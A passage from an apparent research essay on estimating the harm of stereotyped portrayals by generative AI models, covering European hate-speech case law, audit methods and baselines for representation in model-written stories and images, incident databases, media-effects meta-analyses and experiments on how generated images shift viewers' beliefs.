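The European cases contain a rough ranking, seen in the remedies that states must provide. Stereotyping below the "certain level" gives no claim under Article 8. When a public figure engages in extreme stereotyping, as Simeonov did, civil courts must at least weigh the targets' rights against the speaker's. The judges may demand more when people call for violence. In *Beizaras and Levickas v. Lithuania* (2020), a gay couple had posted a photograph of themselves kissing, and strangers responded that gay people should be castrated or burnt. The court held that Lithuania should have investigated whether this was incitement.

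These steps do not depend on severity alone. In a 2019 case about a virulent anti-Roma brochure, the court held that Bulgaria did not have to prosecute anyone. Ilieva (2021), in *Behar and Budinova v. Bulgaria*, says this was because the brochure had not confronted the applicants directly or specifically affected them. The law may therefore rank a threat to a named couple above a worse slander on a million people, partly because it protects individuals more readily than groups.

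The threshold is also uncertain. Ilieva, the lawyer who originally brought the two 2021 cases, points out that the statements in them were so extreme that nobody can tell whether anything milder would be enough. Herring and Robinson also think outcomes will be hard to predict, because many factors are relevant and each case depends on its facts. National courts may set a much lower threshold. In 2016 Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court found harassment when an IT expert in the president's administration used a derogatory word for Roma in the name of a computer file.

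Monetary awards are a worse guide to severity than remedies. Ilieva compares the 2021 cases, in which the applicants received nothing for their injury, with *Lewit v. Austria* (2019), in which a survivor of the Mauthausen concentration camp received 5,000 euros over an article that called the freed prisoners a plague. She asks whether attacks on whole communities must then be less harmful, even when they include Holocaust denial. The awards do not really support that conclusion, because the European court compensates people for what a state failed to do, not for what a politician said, and the applicants in the 2021 cases had asked the Bulgarian courts for an apology and an order against Siderov, not for damages.

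The law, then, mainly offers a threshold, with a few levels of severity above it and hardly any below. An evaluator could reasonably use it to decide that a model that praises Hitler needs fixing before one that draws too few women as engineers. She could not use it to work out how much worse the first model is, or whether the second is worth a week she could spend on pathogen risks.

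## How often generative models produce demeaning or skewed portrayals

Evaluators usually measure how often a model produces demeaning or skewed portrayals by auditing it. They ask the model for stories or pictures of people without saying who the people should be, repeat this many times, label the people who appear, and compare the results with a baseline. Their choices at each step affect the rate they find.

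### How an audit works

Many older tests name a group in the prompt or ask multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. Recent models answer nearly all the multiple-choice questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, scored 99.7 per cent on BBQ, a well-known benchmark, according to Le Jeune and colleagues. But a model that picks the right answers may still write stereotyped stories, and most people who want a story about a doctor don't specify the doctor's gender. Auditors therefore use prompts that leave identity unspecified.

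They also need many samples, because a model gives different answers to the same prompt. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) audited the image models Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 using 3,200 images from four neutral prompts with the same meaning, partly to check whether rewording the prompt affected who appeared.

Labelling gender in text is fairly easy. Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, counted pronouns and titles such as "Ms", a method that was right more than 99 per cent of the time on texts whose gender they had specified. Race is harder, because stories seldom state it. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, inferred it from first names, mainly using the records of 27 million Florida voters who had described their own race. They estimated a 72.3 per cent chance that a Maria is Latina, so they counted each Maria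 in a story as 0.723 of a Latino character. This measures what a name suggests in Florida rather than the character's actual race. That seems reasonable for studying what readers will take from the story, though readers elsewhere may associate the names with different races.

### What to compare the count with

Whether a model's portrayals count as skewed can depend on the baseline. Suppose a model writes 30 stories about American chief executives, and 12 of the executives are women. Women hold 33.0 per cent of these jobs, or about 10 in 30, so by that baseline the model depicts slightly too many women. But women are 49.8 per cent of the population, or about 15 in 30, so by that baseline it depicts too few. With only 30 stories, either gap could easily be chance. With 1,200 women in 3,000 stories, chance would explain neither gap, and the two baselines would still give conflicting results.

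Another possible baseline is equal shares for every category. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) mentions this as a possible target for the leads in television comedies. Equal shares are close to census shares for gender but can be far from them for religion. In a country where 90 per cent of people follow one religion, 8 per cent a second and 2 per cent a third, a model that matched the census would give the smallest religion to 2 of every 100 characters. Equal shares would require about 33.

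The American percentages come from *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026), which asked six leading models to invent a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Between 77 and 100 per cent of each model's characters were women, which is too many by any of these baselines. A larger test, covering 12 places and six roles, scored how far the characters differed from a baseline, from 0 (identical) to 1. Scoring the same characters against equal shares instead of the resident population changed the scores by 0.28 to 0.36 on average, depending on the model.

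Zheng and colleagues prefer the population as a baseline for open-ended requests like this one. They argue that an invented executive, like the picture of a surgeon, isn't a statistic, so an evaluator who wants the workforce baseline should explain why stories ought to reproduce the results of past hiring. They accept that someone simulating a labour market would have a good explanation. They also admit that the population baseline assumes everyone who lives in a place has an equal claim to appear in stories about it. They add that a departure from this baseline is not enough to show unfairness.

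Human writing is another possible baseline. Finkley and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 gave the animal a masculine gender in 65.2 per cent of its stories, compared with 39.8 per cent of similar stories that people had completed. This comparison should be more useful than a census for judging what difference a model makes, since without the model a parent would presumably read a story by a person. Published picture books might be an even better comparison.

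### Who plays the struggling student

Between 16 August and 7 November 2023, Shieh and colleagues collected 500,000 stories from OpenAI's ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4, Anthropic's Claude 2.0, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They wrote 100 prompts about school, work and relationships in the United States and ran each one 1,000 times on every model. In half of the prompts, no character had power over another, as in a request for a story about two romantic partners on a date. The other half had a stronger and a weaker role, such as a star student who helps a struggling one.

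For the first half they calculated a representation ratio, which is a group's share of the characters divided by its share of the population. A ratio of 1 means the two match. In stories about work, the median ratio across the five models was 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African characters, so they appeared about a fifth as often as their share of the population would predict. The other racial minorities had higher ratios, but none exceeded 0.66. White characters had ratios of 1.25 to 1.34. Women appeared slightly more often than their share of the population, while characters with non-binary pronouns appeared about a tenth as often as census figures would suggest.

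Minority characters appeared far more often in the stories with unequal roles, but mostly in the weaker role. Shieh and colleagues measured this with a subordination ratio, which is a group's share of the weaker roles divided by its share of the stronger ones. Across the five models, Maria was the struggling student 13,580 times and the star 364 times, a ratio of about 37. Sarah was the struggling student 5,939 times and the star 10,925 times, a ratio of about 0.5. In the most extreme case in the study's published summary, Claude cast Juan as a struggling student 1,380 times and as a star once.

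Claude 2.0 wrote 15,000 school stories with unequal roles, so Juan was the struggling student in about 9 per cent of them, which is a lot for one name. But the ratio of 1,380 to 1 depends heavily on the single story in which he was the star. Two more such stories, which no reader would have noticed, would have cut the ratio to 460 to 1. The ratio also doesn't mean that readers are 1,380 times as likely to encounter a struggling student named Juan in Claude's stories as in a real school.

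The prompts may also have contributed. One described "an American star student who mentors a struggling student", so only the star was specified as American. Models often made the other student a foreigner. In one of Claude's stories, John, the star of his Spanish class, tutors Maria, who recently moved from Mexico and is struggling with the subject although Spanish is her first language. Taking "American" to mean John and not Maria already relies on a stereotype, but a prompt about two American students might have produced smaller ratios.

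A few names were exceptions. PaLM 2 wrote 1,251 stories in which the star student was called Amari, a name that suggests a Black character. A count of star students by race would therefore make PaLM 2 look better than its other stories might suggest.

Similar skews appear in stories set outside the United States. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* examined more than 7,200 stories by GPT-4 Turbo about weddings and other events in India. Dominant religious and caste groups were far more common in the stories than in the census, even when the prompts encouraged diversity. The paper suggests that the stories were more skewed than the model's training text. This could happen if a model usually chooses the most likely option. A group that appears in 80 per cent of the weddings in the training text might then appear in nearly all the weddings the model generates.

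### More women, described in the same way

The obvious remedy for a group's underrepresentation is to depict more of its members. Mickel and colleagues tested whether this also changes how a model describes them. They asked GPT-3.5 (January 2024 version), GPT-4o-mini (July 2024 version) and Llama 3.1 for biographies and character sketches of people in 63 occupations. On average, all three models wrote about women more often than men, even in many male-dominated occupations. Plumbers, carpenters and some other manual workers were exceptions.

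Mickel and colleagues then looked for words that distinguished the women's texts from the men's within each occupation. They did the same with texts for which they had requested a woman or a man, and measured how similar the sets of words were. The model described women in much the same way whether or not the prompt had asked for a woman. Words about empathy, care and appearance were more typical of women, while words about sports such as basketball and golf distinguished only men's texts. Words about family, however, were more typical of men. On average, the differences between women and men grew from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini.

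Depicting more women can increase the number of stereotyped portrayals, even though an audit that only counted women would show an improvement. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's biographies of women dwell on their looks. If the developer raises the number of women from 30 to 70 in every 100 biographies and that share stays the same, the number that dwell on a woman's looks rises from 6 to 14.

It is unclear how bad this is. A statistical test on many biographies can detect a difference in wording that nobody would notice in a single one, and "compassionate" is hardly an insult, even if it can be part of a stereotype. Since women were previously missing from many of these jobs, most people would probably prefer somewhat stereotyped portrayals of women surgeons to none at all.

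### What audits of newer models have found

StereoTales, by Le Jeune and colleagues, includes models from early 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each prompt specified a situation, such as a job interview, and one trait of the main character, such as a low income, and left the rest to the model. Another trait counted as associated with the specified one if it appeared at least twice as often with that trait as it did overall and the difference was statistically significant. Across roughly 650,000 stories, pooled over ten languages, StereoTales found 784 associations, of which 118 were harmful according to its British raters. Each model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations, and more capable models did no better than the others.

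These counts are a poor guide to how often a user would encounter a harmful story. In Le Jeune and colleagues' data, Jewish characters were 3.5 times as common among high earners as among characters in general. If 1 per cent of all characters were Jewish, only 3.5 per cent of the high earners would be. The list also mixes pairings such as Jews in finance and illiterate farm workers with retired conservatives and people in poor health who have a disability, and all 23 models produced the last two. About eight people rated each pairing, so one or two raters could decide whether it counted.

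An audit in English alone would miss many harmful associations, because roughly half of those a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. In English, for example, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. Telling models to avoid stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, but encouraging diverse and inclusive characters did not. This fits Mickel and colleagues' finding that more varied characters can still be stereotyped.

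Le Jeune and colleagues also asked the models to rate how harmful the associations were. The correlation between the models' ratings and people's was 0.62, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking. Models and people agreed in 77 per cent of cases on whether an association was harmful, close to the roughly 80 per cent agreement between models. Models rated stereotypes about income, education, age, religion and immigration as less harmful than people did, and stereotypes about gender as more harmful. The average gaps were at most about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Still, a company that relied on a model to check its outputs would be most likely to overlook stereotypes about class, which are among those that models produce most.

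The clearest change since the earliest models is that newer ones give more of the professional jobs to women. Mickel and colleagues cite earlier research that found GPT-2 and GPT-3 linked most jobs, or at least the male-dominated ones, with men. By 2026, the models that Zheng and colleagues tested made nearly every chief executive a woman, so developers may have over-corrected. But the change is uneven. GPT-5.4 made 60 per cent of its main characters women, while GPT-5 Mini, from the same company, made 60 per cent of them men. Animals in children's stories are still rarely female.

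Even the direction of a skew can depend on the prompts. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) found modestly more men than women in 360 stories about workers by GPT-3.5, one of the models that Mickel and colleagues had found to favour women. It is therefore risky to judge whether models have improved by comparing audits that used different prompts in different years. Claude 2.0's treatment of Juan and the StereoTales counts may not hold for later models.

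### What people report

An audit records what a model writes for an auditor, but it can't show how many users make similar requests or how the answers affect them. A user who dislikes a story can also ask for another. Reports of incidents outside the laboratory might seem a better guide to what users encounter.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analyses 499 such incidents from two public databases. Two researchers read each report and recorded up to two harms. Stereotyping appeared in 12 incidents (about 2 per cent) and toxic content in 48, compared with 108 for impersonation or identity theft.

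The 2 per cent figure is not a reliable measure of stereotyping's share of the harm. Both databases define an incident as a single event, so they seldom include harm that builds up over many outputs. People report events like Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, but they are less likely to report the shortage of female pigs, which has no date or obvious victim. Li and colleagues add that sensational subjects such as deepfakes are probably overreported. When an incident involved more than two harms, they kept only the two most severe, which may also have removed some stereotyping. They also assumed the worst case when a report didn't make clear whether anyone had suffered, so the 12 incidents may include some in which nobody was harmed.

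Audits and incident reports thus err in different directions. An audit can detect a faint pattern that no user has noticed, while incident databases over-represent events dramatic enough for someone to write up. The two can't sensibly be averaged, because audits give a rate per story and databases give a number of reports, and nobody knows what share of stereotyped outputs is reported.

### What an estimate of total exposure needs

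Total exposure is *p × n*, where *p* is the rate of the portrayal and *n* is the number of viewings. Estimating total exposure from an audit would require knowing how many real requests resemble the auditors' prompts and how many people view each result.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's models answer a billion requests a week and that 1 per cent of these ask for a story or picture of people whose identity the user doesn't specify. If 5 per cent of the results are stereotyped and one person sees each result, there are 500,000 exposures to stereotypes a week. If the share of relevant requests were 0.1 per cent, there would be 50,000, and if it were 10 per cent, 5 million. The audits above can't narrow that range, even with more stories.

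For a skew, the number of outputs each person sees matters more than the total number seen by everyone. If a child heard 50 of the animal stories, at the rates Finkley and colleagues found, about 20 would have a masculine animal and, on average, only one would have a feminine animal. About a third of such children would never hear of a feminine animal. If 50 children heard one story each, the total would be the same, but no child would have heard enough stories to encounter the pattern.

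Companies could supply much of what is missing by having people label a random sample of real conversations in several languages, with safeguards for privacy. They would also need to record how often the same user sees the same portrayal, and whether that user belongs to the group portrayed, since only members of the group can feel personally insulted. Even then, the logs would miss some viewers. If a teacher pastes a generated picture into a worksheet for 30 pupils, the company's records may show only one viewer.

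## Whether stereotyped media change their audiences

Audits and company logs can't show how a stereotyped portrayal affects the people who see it. Researchers were studying this in films by the 1930s, and they have since studied television, news and advertisements. Their results give a first idea of how large *e*, the average effect of a viewing, might be for generative models.

### How a portrayal might change someone

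Cultivation theory, which George Gerbner and his colleagues developed in the 1970s, holds that people who watch television for years may slowly come to picture society as television shows it, because they see the same kinds of people in the same roles thousands of times. Researchers count the characters in programmes and then survey viewers without mentioning television. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research*, men outnumbered women by three to one on American prime-time television, and crime was at least ten times as common as in the real world. If the theory is right, heavy viewers' beliefs should be closer to this picture than light viewers' beliefs. The theory suits the children's stories with hardly any female characters, because it doesn't require any single story to have a noticeable effect.

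Priming is much quicker. A news report about a Black suspect may bring to mind a viewer's association between Black people and crime, which may influence her next judgment. She need not learn anything new, and the effect may soon wear off.

Media can also substitute for meeting people, which psychologists call mediated contact. A viewer may come to feel that he knows a Muslim character in a series, or may watch someone like himself make friends with one. He may then feel less anxiety about Muslims and more empathy for them if the encounter goes well, or the reverse if it goes badly.

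Stereotype threat affects only the people whom the stereotype is about. If a woman who cares about mathematics sees an advertisement showing a silly, helpless woman before a mathematics test, she may worry about confirming a low opinion of women, even if she doesn't believe the stereotype. According to the theory, the worry takes up working memory that she needs for the test, so she does worse, and in time she may avoid the subject. If priming were the cause, men who saw the advertisement would do worse too, so researchers can tell the two mechanisms apart by testing both sexes.

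### What the pooled studies found

Single studies in this field often disagree, so the most useful evidence comes from meta-analyses, which average the effect sizes from many studies. Most report the average as a correlation, r.

*Television, Continuity, and Change* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2021) pooled 3,842 effect sizes from 406 separate samples across five decades of cultivation research. The average correlation between watching television and holding the beliefs it would suggest was .107, little changed from the .09 in Morgan and Shanahan's earlier analysis, *Two Decades of Cultivation Research*. *Cultivation and social media* (2023), by the same three researchers, found a correlation of .123 across 66 samples. None of these figures is an estimate for stereotypes alone, because cultivation researchers ask about many beliefs, including how common violence is.

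The results for attitudes to ethnic minorities are less favourable to cultivation theory. Simons, Jaspers and van Tubergen (2026), in *Media influences on ethnic majority attitudes toward ethnic minorities*, pooled 1,587 effect sizes from 155 articles, covering about 350,000 people. They found no significant relation between how much media people consumed and their attitudes. The tone of the coverage was weakly related to attitudes, and the relation was stronger for negative coverage than for positive coverage. One possible reason for the difference is that cultivation theory assumes most programmes show much the same world. That was a fair assumption when a few networks dominated television, but someone who spent five hours a day on media in 2020 could have been watching almost anything.

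Studies of particular portrayals find larger effects. Banas, Bessarabova and Massey (2020), in *Meta-Analysis on Mediated Contact and Prejudice*, pooled 79 cases with 21,857 participants. Negative contact through media was associated with more prejudice (r = .31) and positive contact with less (r = -.23). Changes in anxiety and empathy helped explain both results. Similarly, across 49 studies with 10,215 participants, negative media stereotypes of Black people correlated at .22 with audiences' attitudes towards them. These results are typical of the field, since *Sixty years of quantitative communication research summarized* reports an average correlation of .21 across 149 meta-analyses on all kinds of communication.

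Madriaza and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of exposure to hate, the most hostile material. They report effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. For two groups of equal size, a correlation of .31 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.65, and .107 to about 0.22. In experiments, people who had seen hateful content expressed attitudes to its targets that were 0.41 standard deviations more negative. The confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from almost zero to 0.82. Exposure did not increase support for political violence. In two experiments, depressive symptoms rose by 1.1 standard deviations, which is a very large effect, yet exposure did not seem to produce negative emotions about the content itself. These results are hard to reconcile, and two experiments are too few to rely on.

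The studies are consistent with the idea that openly hostile portrayals affect audiences two or three times as much as a general skew, but they don't establish it. Much of the evidence on particular portrayals comes from experiments, while most of the evidence on general viewing comes from surveys. Banas and colleagues found stronger effects in experiments than in surveys, so part of the gap may come from the difference in method.

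### What a correlation of .107 amounts to

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other. The square of .107 is about .011, so differences in television viewing account for about 1 per cent of the variation in viewers' beliefs.

The same correlation looks larger in the kind of two-by-two table that Rosenthal and Rubin introduced. Suppose there are 100 heavy viewers and 100 light viewers, and half of the 200 hold some belief that television encourages. If viewing and belief were unrelated, 50 people in each group would hold it. With a correlation of .107, about 55 heavy viewers and 45 light viewers would. This slightly overstates the difference, because most beliefs and viewing habits are matters of degree. If both follow bell curves and we divide each at its midpoint, the split is closer to 53 to 47.

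Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, think that squaring correlations misleads people into dismissing effects that matter. They argue that even a correlation of .05, if reliably estimated, can have consequences in the "not-very-long run". *Meaningful Associations Redux* repeats a standard example from baseball. The result of a single turn at bat correlates with a player's season average at only about .056, but a player bats hundreds of times in a season.

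A small effect on each person can also be large across a population. Suppose a country had 10 million heavy television viewers and 10 million light ones, and that 55% of the heavy viewers and 45% of the light ones believed some minority was dangerous. A million more heavy viewers than light ones would then hold that belief. If television caused the whole difference, few people would call the effect negligible.

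Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) argue in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* that people who claim small effects add up must provide evidence that they do. A batter's turns add up because the season's average is calculated from them, but attitudes may not work the same way. People may get used to a portrayal and stop reacting to it. Banas and colleagues found that longer exposure to mediated contact had no more effect on prejudice than shorter exposure, which is evidence against simple addition, at least over the periods studied.

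The .107 compares people who habitually watch a lot of television with people who habitually watch little, so it already includes whatever years of viewing have done. Multiplying it by years of viewing would count those years twice. Only the effect of a single exposure, which researchers measure in experiments, could sensibly go into *p × n × e × t*.

The correlation may not reflect an effect of television. In large sets of data about people, nearly everything is slightly correlated with everything else, which psychologists call the crud factor. Primbs and colleagues note that in some areas it may produce correlations as large as .10. Poor health, for example, could both keep people at home watching television and make them more afraid of crime. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?* lists other sources of noise,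 such as participants who guess what the researcher hopes to find or answer mischievously. When one questionnaire asks about both viewing and beliefs, a person's general style of answering can make the two correlate. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan found larger effects in studies that used questionnaires than in those that used other methods, so some of the .107 is probably noise of this kind.

### Which way the influence runs

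Even if media use and prejudice are correlated, the prejudice may have come first. Someone who already dislikes immigrants may choose a news channel that is hostile to them, and a survey would then show that the channel's viewers are more prejudiced. AURA Lab's *Cultivation theory* reports critics' finding that correlations between viewing and beliefs can shrink or vanish when researchers control for other differences between viewers.

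Experiments deal with this problem by randomly assigning what each person sees. A typical experiment shows people clips or articles and then gives them a questionnaire or test in the same session. It can show that a portrayal is able to shift people's answers, but not that the shift lasts until they next hire or vote. The setting may exaggerate the effect, since participants are paying attention to material they might have ignored at home. It may also hide part of the effect. Karsay, Knoll and Matthes (2017), in *Sexualizing Media Use and Self-Objectification*, point out that what people see in a laboratory is a tiny fraction of what they see in daily life. People in the control group have seen the same stereotypes all their lives, so the experiment measures only the effect of a few more minutes of exposure.

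Studies, especially small ones, are also easier to publish when they show an effect. This makes pooled averages too large, and they may shrink as methods improve. *Is time of the essence?* (2026) examined seven theories of media effects, using results from more than 525,000 participants, and found that effect sizes had declined. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan found that cultivation effects held steady over the decades, which counts in the theory's favour, although constant noise would produce the same pattern.

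### The trouble with stereotype threat

Stereotype threat once seemed to have the best evidence of any of these mechanisms. In a well-known series of experiments, women who had watched stereotyped television commercials did worse on a mathematics test, and were less interested in a leadership role, than women who had watched other commercials. *Do mass mediated stereotypes harm members of negatively stereotyped groups?* (Appel and Weber, 2017) pooled these with similar studies, 33 experiments in all with 1,831 participants. Members of the stereotyped groups did worse, or identified less with the subject concerned, by an average of 0.38 standard deviations. People outside those groups were not harmed, which fits stereotype threat better than priming.

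The individual results are less reassuring. Seven of the experiments included fewer than 35 members of the stereotyped group, and all seven found effects of between 0.7 and 0.9 standard deviations. Five included more than 100, and three of those found almost no effect or a slight one in the opposite direction. The largest, with 204 Latino students who watched clips from popular television shows, found a difference of 0.02. This pattern suggests that small studies that found no effect went unpublished. Appel and Weber applied a standard correction for this, which left a smaller but still significant effect, with a confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.36. However, such corrections are guesses about the unpublished studies.

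Large preregistered replications are much better evidence, and they have not supported the theory. Stoevenbelt and colleagues (2026), in a *Registered Replication Report*, repeated a 2005 experiment in eight new studies. The original, with 45 women, found that they scored 0.82 standard deviations lower when a mathematics test was presented as a measure of gender differences. Among 822 women in the new studies, the difference was 0.006 standard deviations. Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2018), in *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores*, found no effect on girls in an experiment with 2,064 Dutch pupils, even among those who were especially anxious about mathematics. Alston, Darity and colleagues found no effect on Black students at a historically Black university.

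These replications used instructions or reminders in the test setting, not advertisements or television clips, so they don't directly contradict Appel and Weber. But they make it less likely that stereotyped media lower test scores. If telling a woman that a test compares the sexes doesn't lower her score, seeing a foolish character in a commercial beforehand probably won't either. Appel and Weber suggest that people may find it easier to keep a commercial separate from a test than to ignore what the examiner tells them.

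The psychologist Mary Murphy still defends the theory of stereotype threat. In *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, she argues that threat is a person's worry about how others will see them, and that lower marks are only a possible result, most likely on a hard test with a lot at stake. She also says that stereotypes about women and mathematics have weakened since the 1990s, while effects on Black people's performance persist. Her point about high stakes fits poorly with the meta-analysis by Shewach and colleagues, which found negligible to small effects. In *Largest meta analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat range from negligible to small*, Shewach told PsyPost that the phenomenon may exist, but he questions the evidence that it systematically affects ability tests in high-stakes settings. A larger test of the claim about race, the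 Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA005*, is under way. Murphy helped design the project, which aims to recruit about 2,700 Black students at 27 American sites and compare several ways of raising and lowering threat.

Murphy has stronger evidence for the worry itself. She cites research with more than 8,500 people that found concern about being devalued across race, age, religion and many other identities. That concern is an experiential harm, and it would matter even if everyone's marks stayed the same. The replications also measured marks rather than ambitions. In Appel and Weber's analysis, the effect on interest in a subject or career was twice as large as the effect on performance (0.53 against 0.26). Santoniccolo, Trombetta and colleagues (2023) also conclude in their literature review, *Gender and Media Representations*, that stereotyped portrayals stifle women's career ambitions.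 But the 14 experiments on interest had only about 50 participants each, and small samples were also a weakness of the experiments that failed to replicate.

### What carries over to generative models

Cultivation theory depends on heavy exposure to a consistent message. A few models used by everybody could supply the consistency that television has lost, but so far they don't reliably agree. GPT-5.4 made most of its main characters women, while GPT-5 Mini made most of them men. Exposure is also modest. A child who hears a five-minute generated story every night gets about 30 hours a year, whereas two hours of television a day comes to 730. If 730 hours a year produce a correlation of about .1, the stories alone would probably have an effect too small to detect. They would matter more if schoolbooks, games and advertisements came from models with the same skew.

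Research on mediated contact seems easier to apply because it concerns how people respond to particular characters. Banas and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of getting to know a character and watching other people interact, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on one format. A generated story about a thieving Roma neighbour might then affect readers about as much as a similar story by a human writer. The same research gives some reason to expect that a sympathetic Roma character would reduce prejudice, and an account of the model's total effect would have to include that.

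It is unclear whether interaction makes a portrayal more powerful. In *Cultivation and social media*, effects were smaller when researchers measured active use. A user who asks for a story and edits it might treat it as a draft rather than as information about the world. But when Karsay and colleagues pooled 50 studies of whether sexualised media lead people to value themselves for their looks, they found an average correlation of .19, with stronger effects for video games and online media than for television. Playing as a character may draw people in further than watching one. A long conversation with a chatbot could resemble either editing a draft or playing a character.

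Chatbots tailor stories to their users, which makes the direction of influence even harder to establish. A viewer can only choose among existing programmes, but a chatbot's user can ask for exactly the story he wants, and the model may also pick up his views from what he has already written. If a survey found that people whose chatbots produced hostile stories about immigrants disliked immigrants more, the most likely explanation would be that they had asked for those stories. Such stories may have little effect on someone already hostile, but more on a user who asked for a story about a neighbour without saying what the neighbour should be like.

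## Whether stereotyped AI output changes the people who see it

Several teams have randomly assigned people to see different pictures from image generators or search engines, then measured their beliefs, distress or hiring preferences. The results seem to conflict, partly because the teams asked quite different questions.

### Stereotypes that people already know

Wang and colleagues asked 600 people to imagine that a page of search results came from the photo album on their own phone. Some saw results for "oven" in which the software had wrongly found ovens in three photographs of women. Others saw the same mistake with photographs of men, or saw the women wrongly matched with "bowl", an object that people don't associate with either sex. A second version replaced the oven and bowl with a hair dryer and a toothbrush.

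Participants then said who uses ovens, who tends to be the homemaker, how warm and competent women are, and how they felt about women. They also wrote tags and captions for new pictures, a realistic test of behaviour because online workers like them often label the pictures that train other software. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour.

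A separate group of 100 people rated how personally harmful they found various errors, from 0 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). They rated errors that fitted a stereotype 0.62 points worse than neutral ones. The gap was 1.06 points among women, while the men's gap of 0.18 could easily have been chance. Another 300 people rated how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed the errors made them. Women rated stereotyped errors 0.67 points worse than neutral ones, and men rated them 0.33 points worse. But men found errors that broke a stereotype 0.34 points worse than errors that fitted one. This was the reaction to lipstick on men mentioned earlier, and it did not occur with objects that nobody wears, such as trucks.

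A point on this scale is a modest amount of distress, and asking people how harmful an error is may prompt them to find harm in it. The comparison with neutral errors controls for any general tendency to complain, but some participants may still have recognised a stereotype and given the answer they thought they ought to give. The researchers compare the task to reading about such errors in the news. The ratings may therefore reflect how people judge a pattern once somebody points it out, rather than how they feel when they come across a single mistake.

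The lack of any change in beliefs is also weak evidence that stereotyped output is harmless, because seeing three misfiled photographs adds very little to a lifetime of seeing women in kitchens.

Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) showed people more images in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*. Across three studies, 1,881 participants thought they were evaluating a new image generator. Most chose prompts from a menu that included 12 occupations, such as physicist and nurse, and saw four pictures for each. In the first study, which had 833 participants, one group saw only the stereotypical sex in every job. A second group saw it in three pictures out of four, which is closer to what the generator Stable Diffusion produced. A third saw equal numbers of women and men, and a fourth saw the stereotype reversed, with female physicists and male nurses. The comparison group saw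 only objects such as books and DVDs.

Everyone then took an implicit association test, in which people sort words as fast as they can with two keys. A positive score means someone is quicker when "he" and "genius" share a key than when "she" and "genius" do, which researchers read as an automatic association between men and brilliance. The comparison group averaged 0.20. People who had seen only stereotyped pictures averaged 0.18, and those for whom three out of four pictures were stereotyped averaged 0.15, so the stereotyped pictures did not raise the association. The upper ends of the confidence intervals were increases of 0.16 and 0.09 standard deviations, respectively. The reversed pictures lowered the average to 0.10, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations. No set of pictures changed how strongly people said they agreed that men are more brilliant.

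The benefit of reversed pictures did not replicate well. In the second study, with 523 people, the difference from the comparison group shrank to 0.13 standard deviations and was no longer significant, though the difference from people who had seen no pictures was just significant. In the third, with 525 people, those who saw reversed pictures scored slightly higher than the comparison group. A simple average of the three results is a reduction of about 0.11 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Sim and colleagues note that they ran the third study in February 2025, shortly after a presidential inauguration, when people may have been tired of news about diversity. That is possible, but the effect also shrank in the second study, so it was probably small to begin with.

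Few users would want counter-stereotyped pictures anyway. When the third group of participants chose a policy for image generators, only 4 per cent chose such pictures, while 44 per cent wanted pictures that match the real share of women and men in each job and 32 per cent wanted equal numbers. In 17 interviews for *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) similarly found that people often thought stereotyped images were closer to what they had expected.

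### Estimates of who does which job

Other teams have found that generated pictures do change people's answers. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of financial managers, and 85 per cent of the results showed white men. They then ran an experiment with 100 participants. In each of 100 trials, a participant saw six faces (a white, an Asian and a Black man, and a white, an Asian and a Black woman) and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. Some participants then looked at the generated pictures, three at a time for a second and a half, while the others looked at fractals. Everyone then repeated the task.

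Participants picked the white man 32.4 per cent of the time before seeing the generated managers and 38.2 per cent after. Among those who saw fractals instead, the share fell from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent. Compared with the fractals, the generated pictures raised the share by about 7 percentage points (confidence interval 1 to 13), and Glickman and Sharot found the effect again in a follow-up.

This change in belief needn't involve a lower opinion of anyone. The participants had just seen pictures labelled as financial managers, so it was natural to treat the pictures as evidence about who does the job. The evidence was misleading, since men hold only 44.3 per cent of these jobs in the United States. A girl who drew the same conclusion might give up on a career in finance, even if she still thought women were capable of it.

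The same applies to the survey experiments in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024). Participants looked at six generated pictures, described the person in each, and then estimated a percentage. In one experiment, they estimated the share of American chefs, dietitians or journalists who are white, and in another, the share of people in jobs such as accountancy who are men. In the other two, they estimated the share of Middle Eastern men who have beards and the share of Middle Eastern women who cover their heads. For each question, 135 other people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures.

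Uniform sets, such as six male accountants or six bearded men, raised the estimates on three of the four questions. The exception was the estimated share of white people in a profession, which six white faces did not significantly change. Mixed sets lowered all four estimates. It made no significant difference whether participants thought the pictures came from an AI system or an artist.

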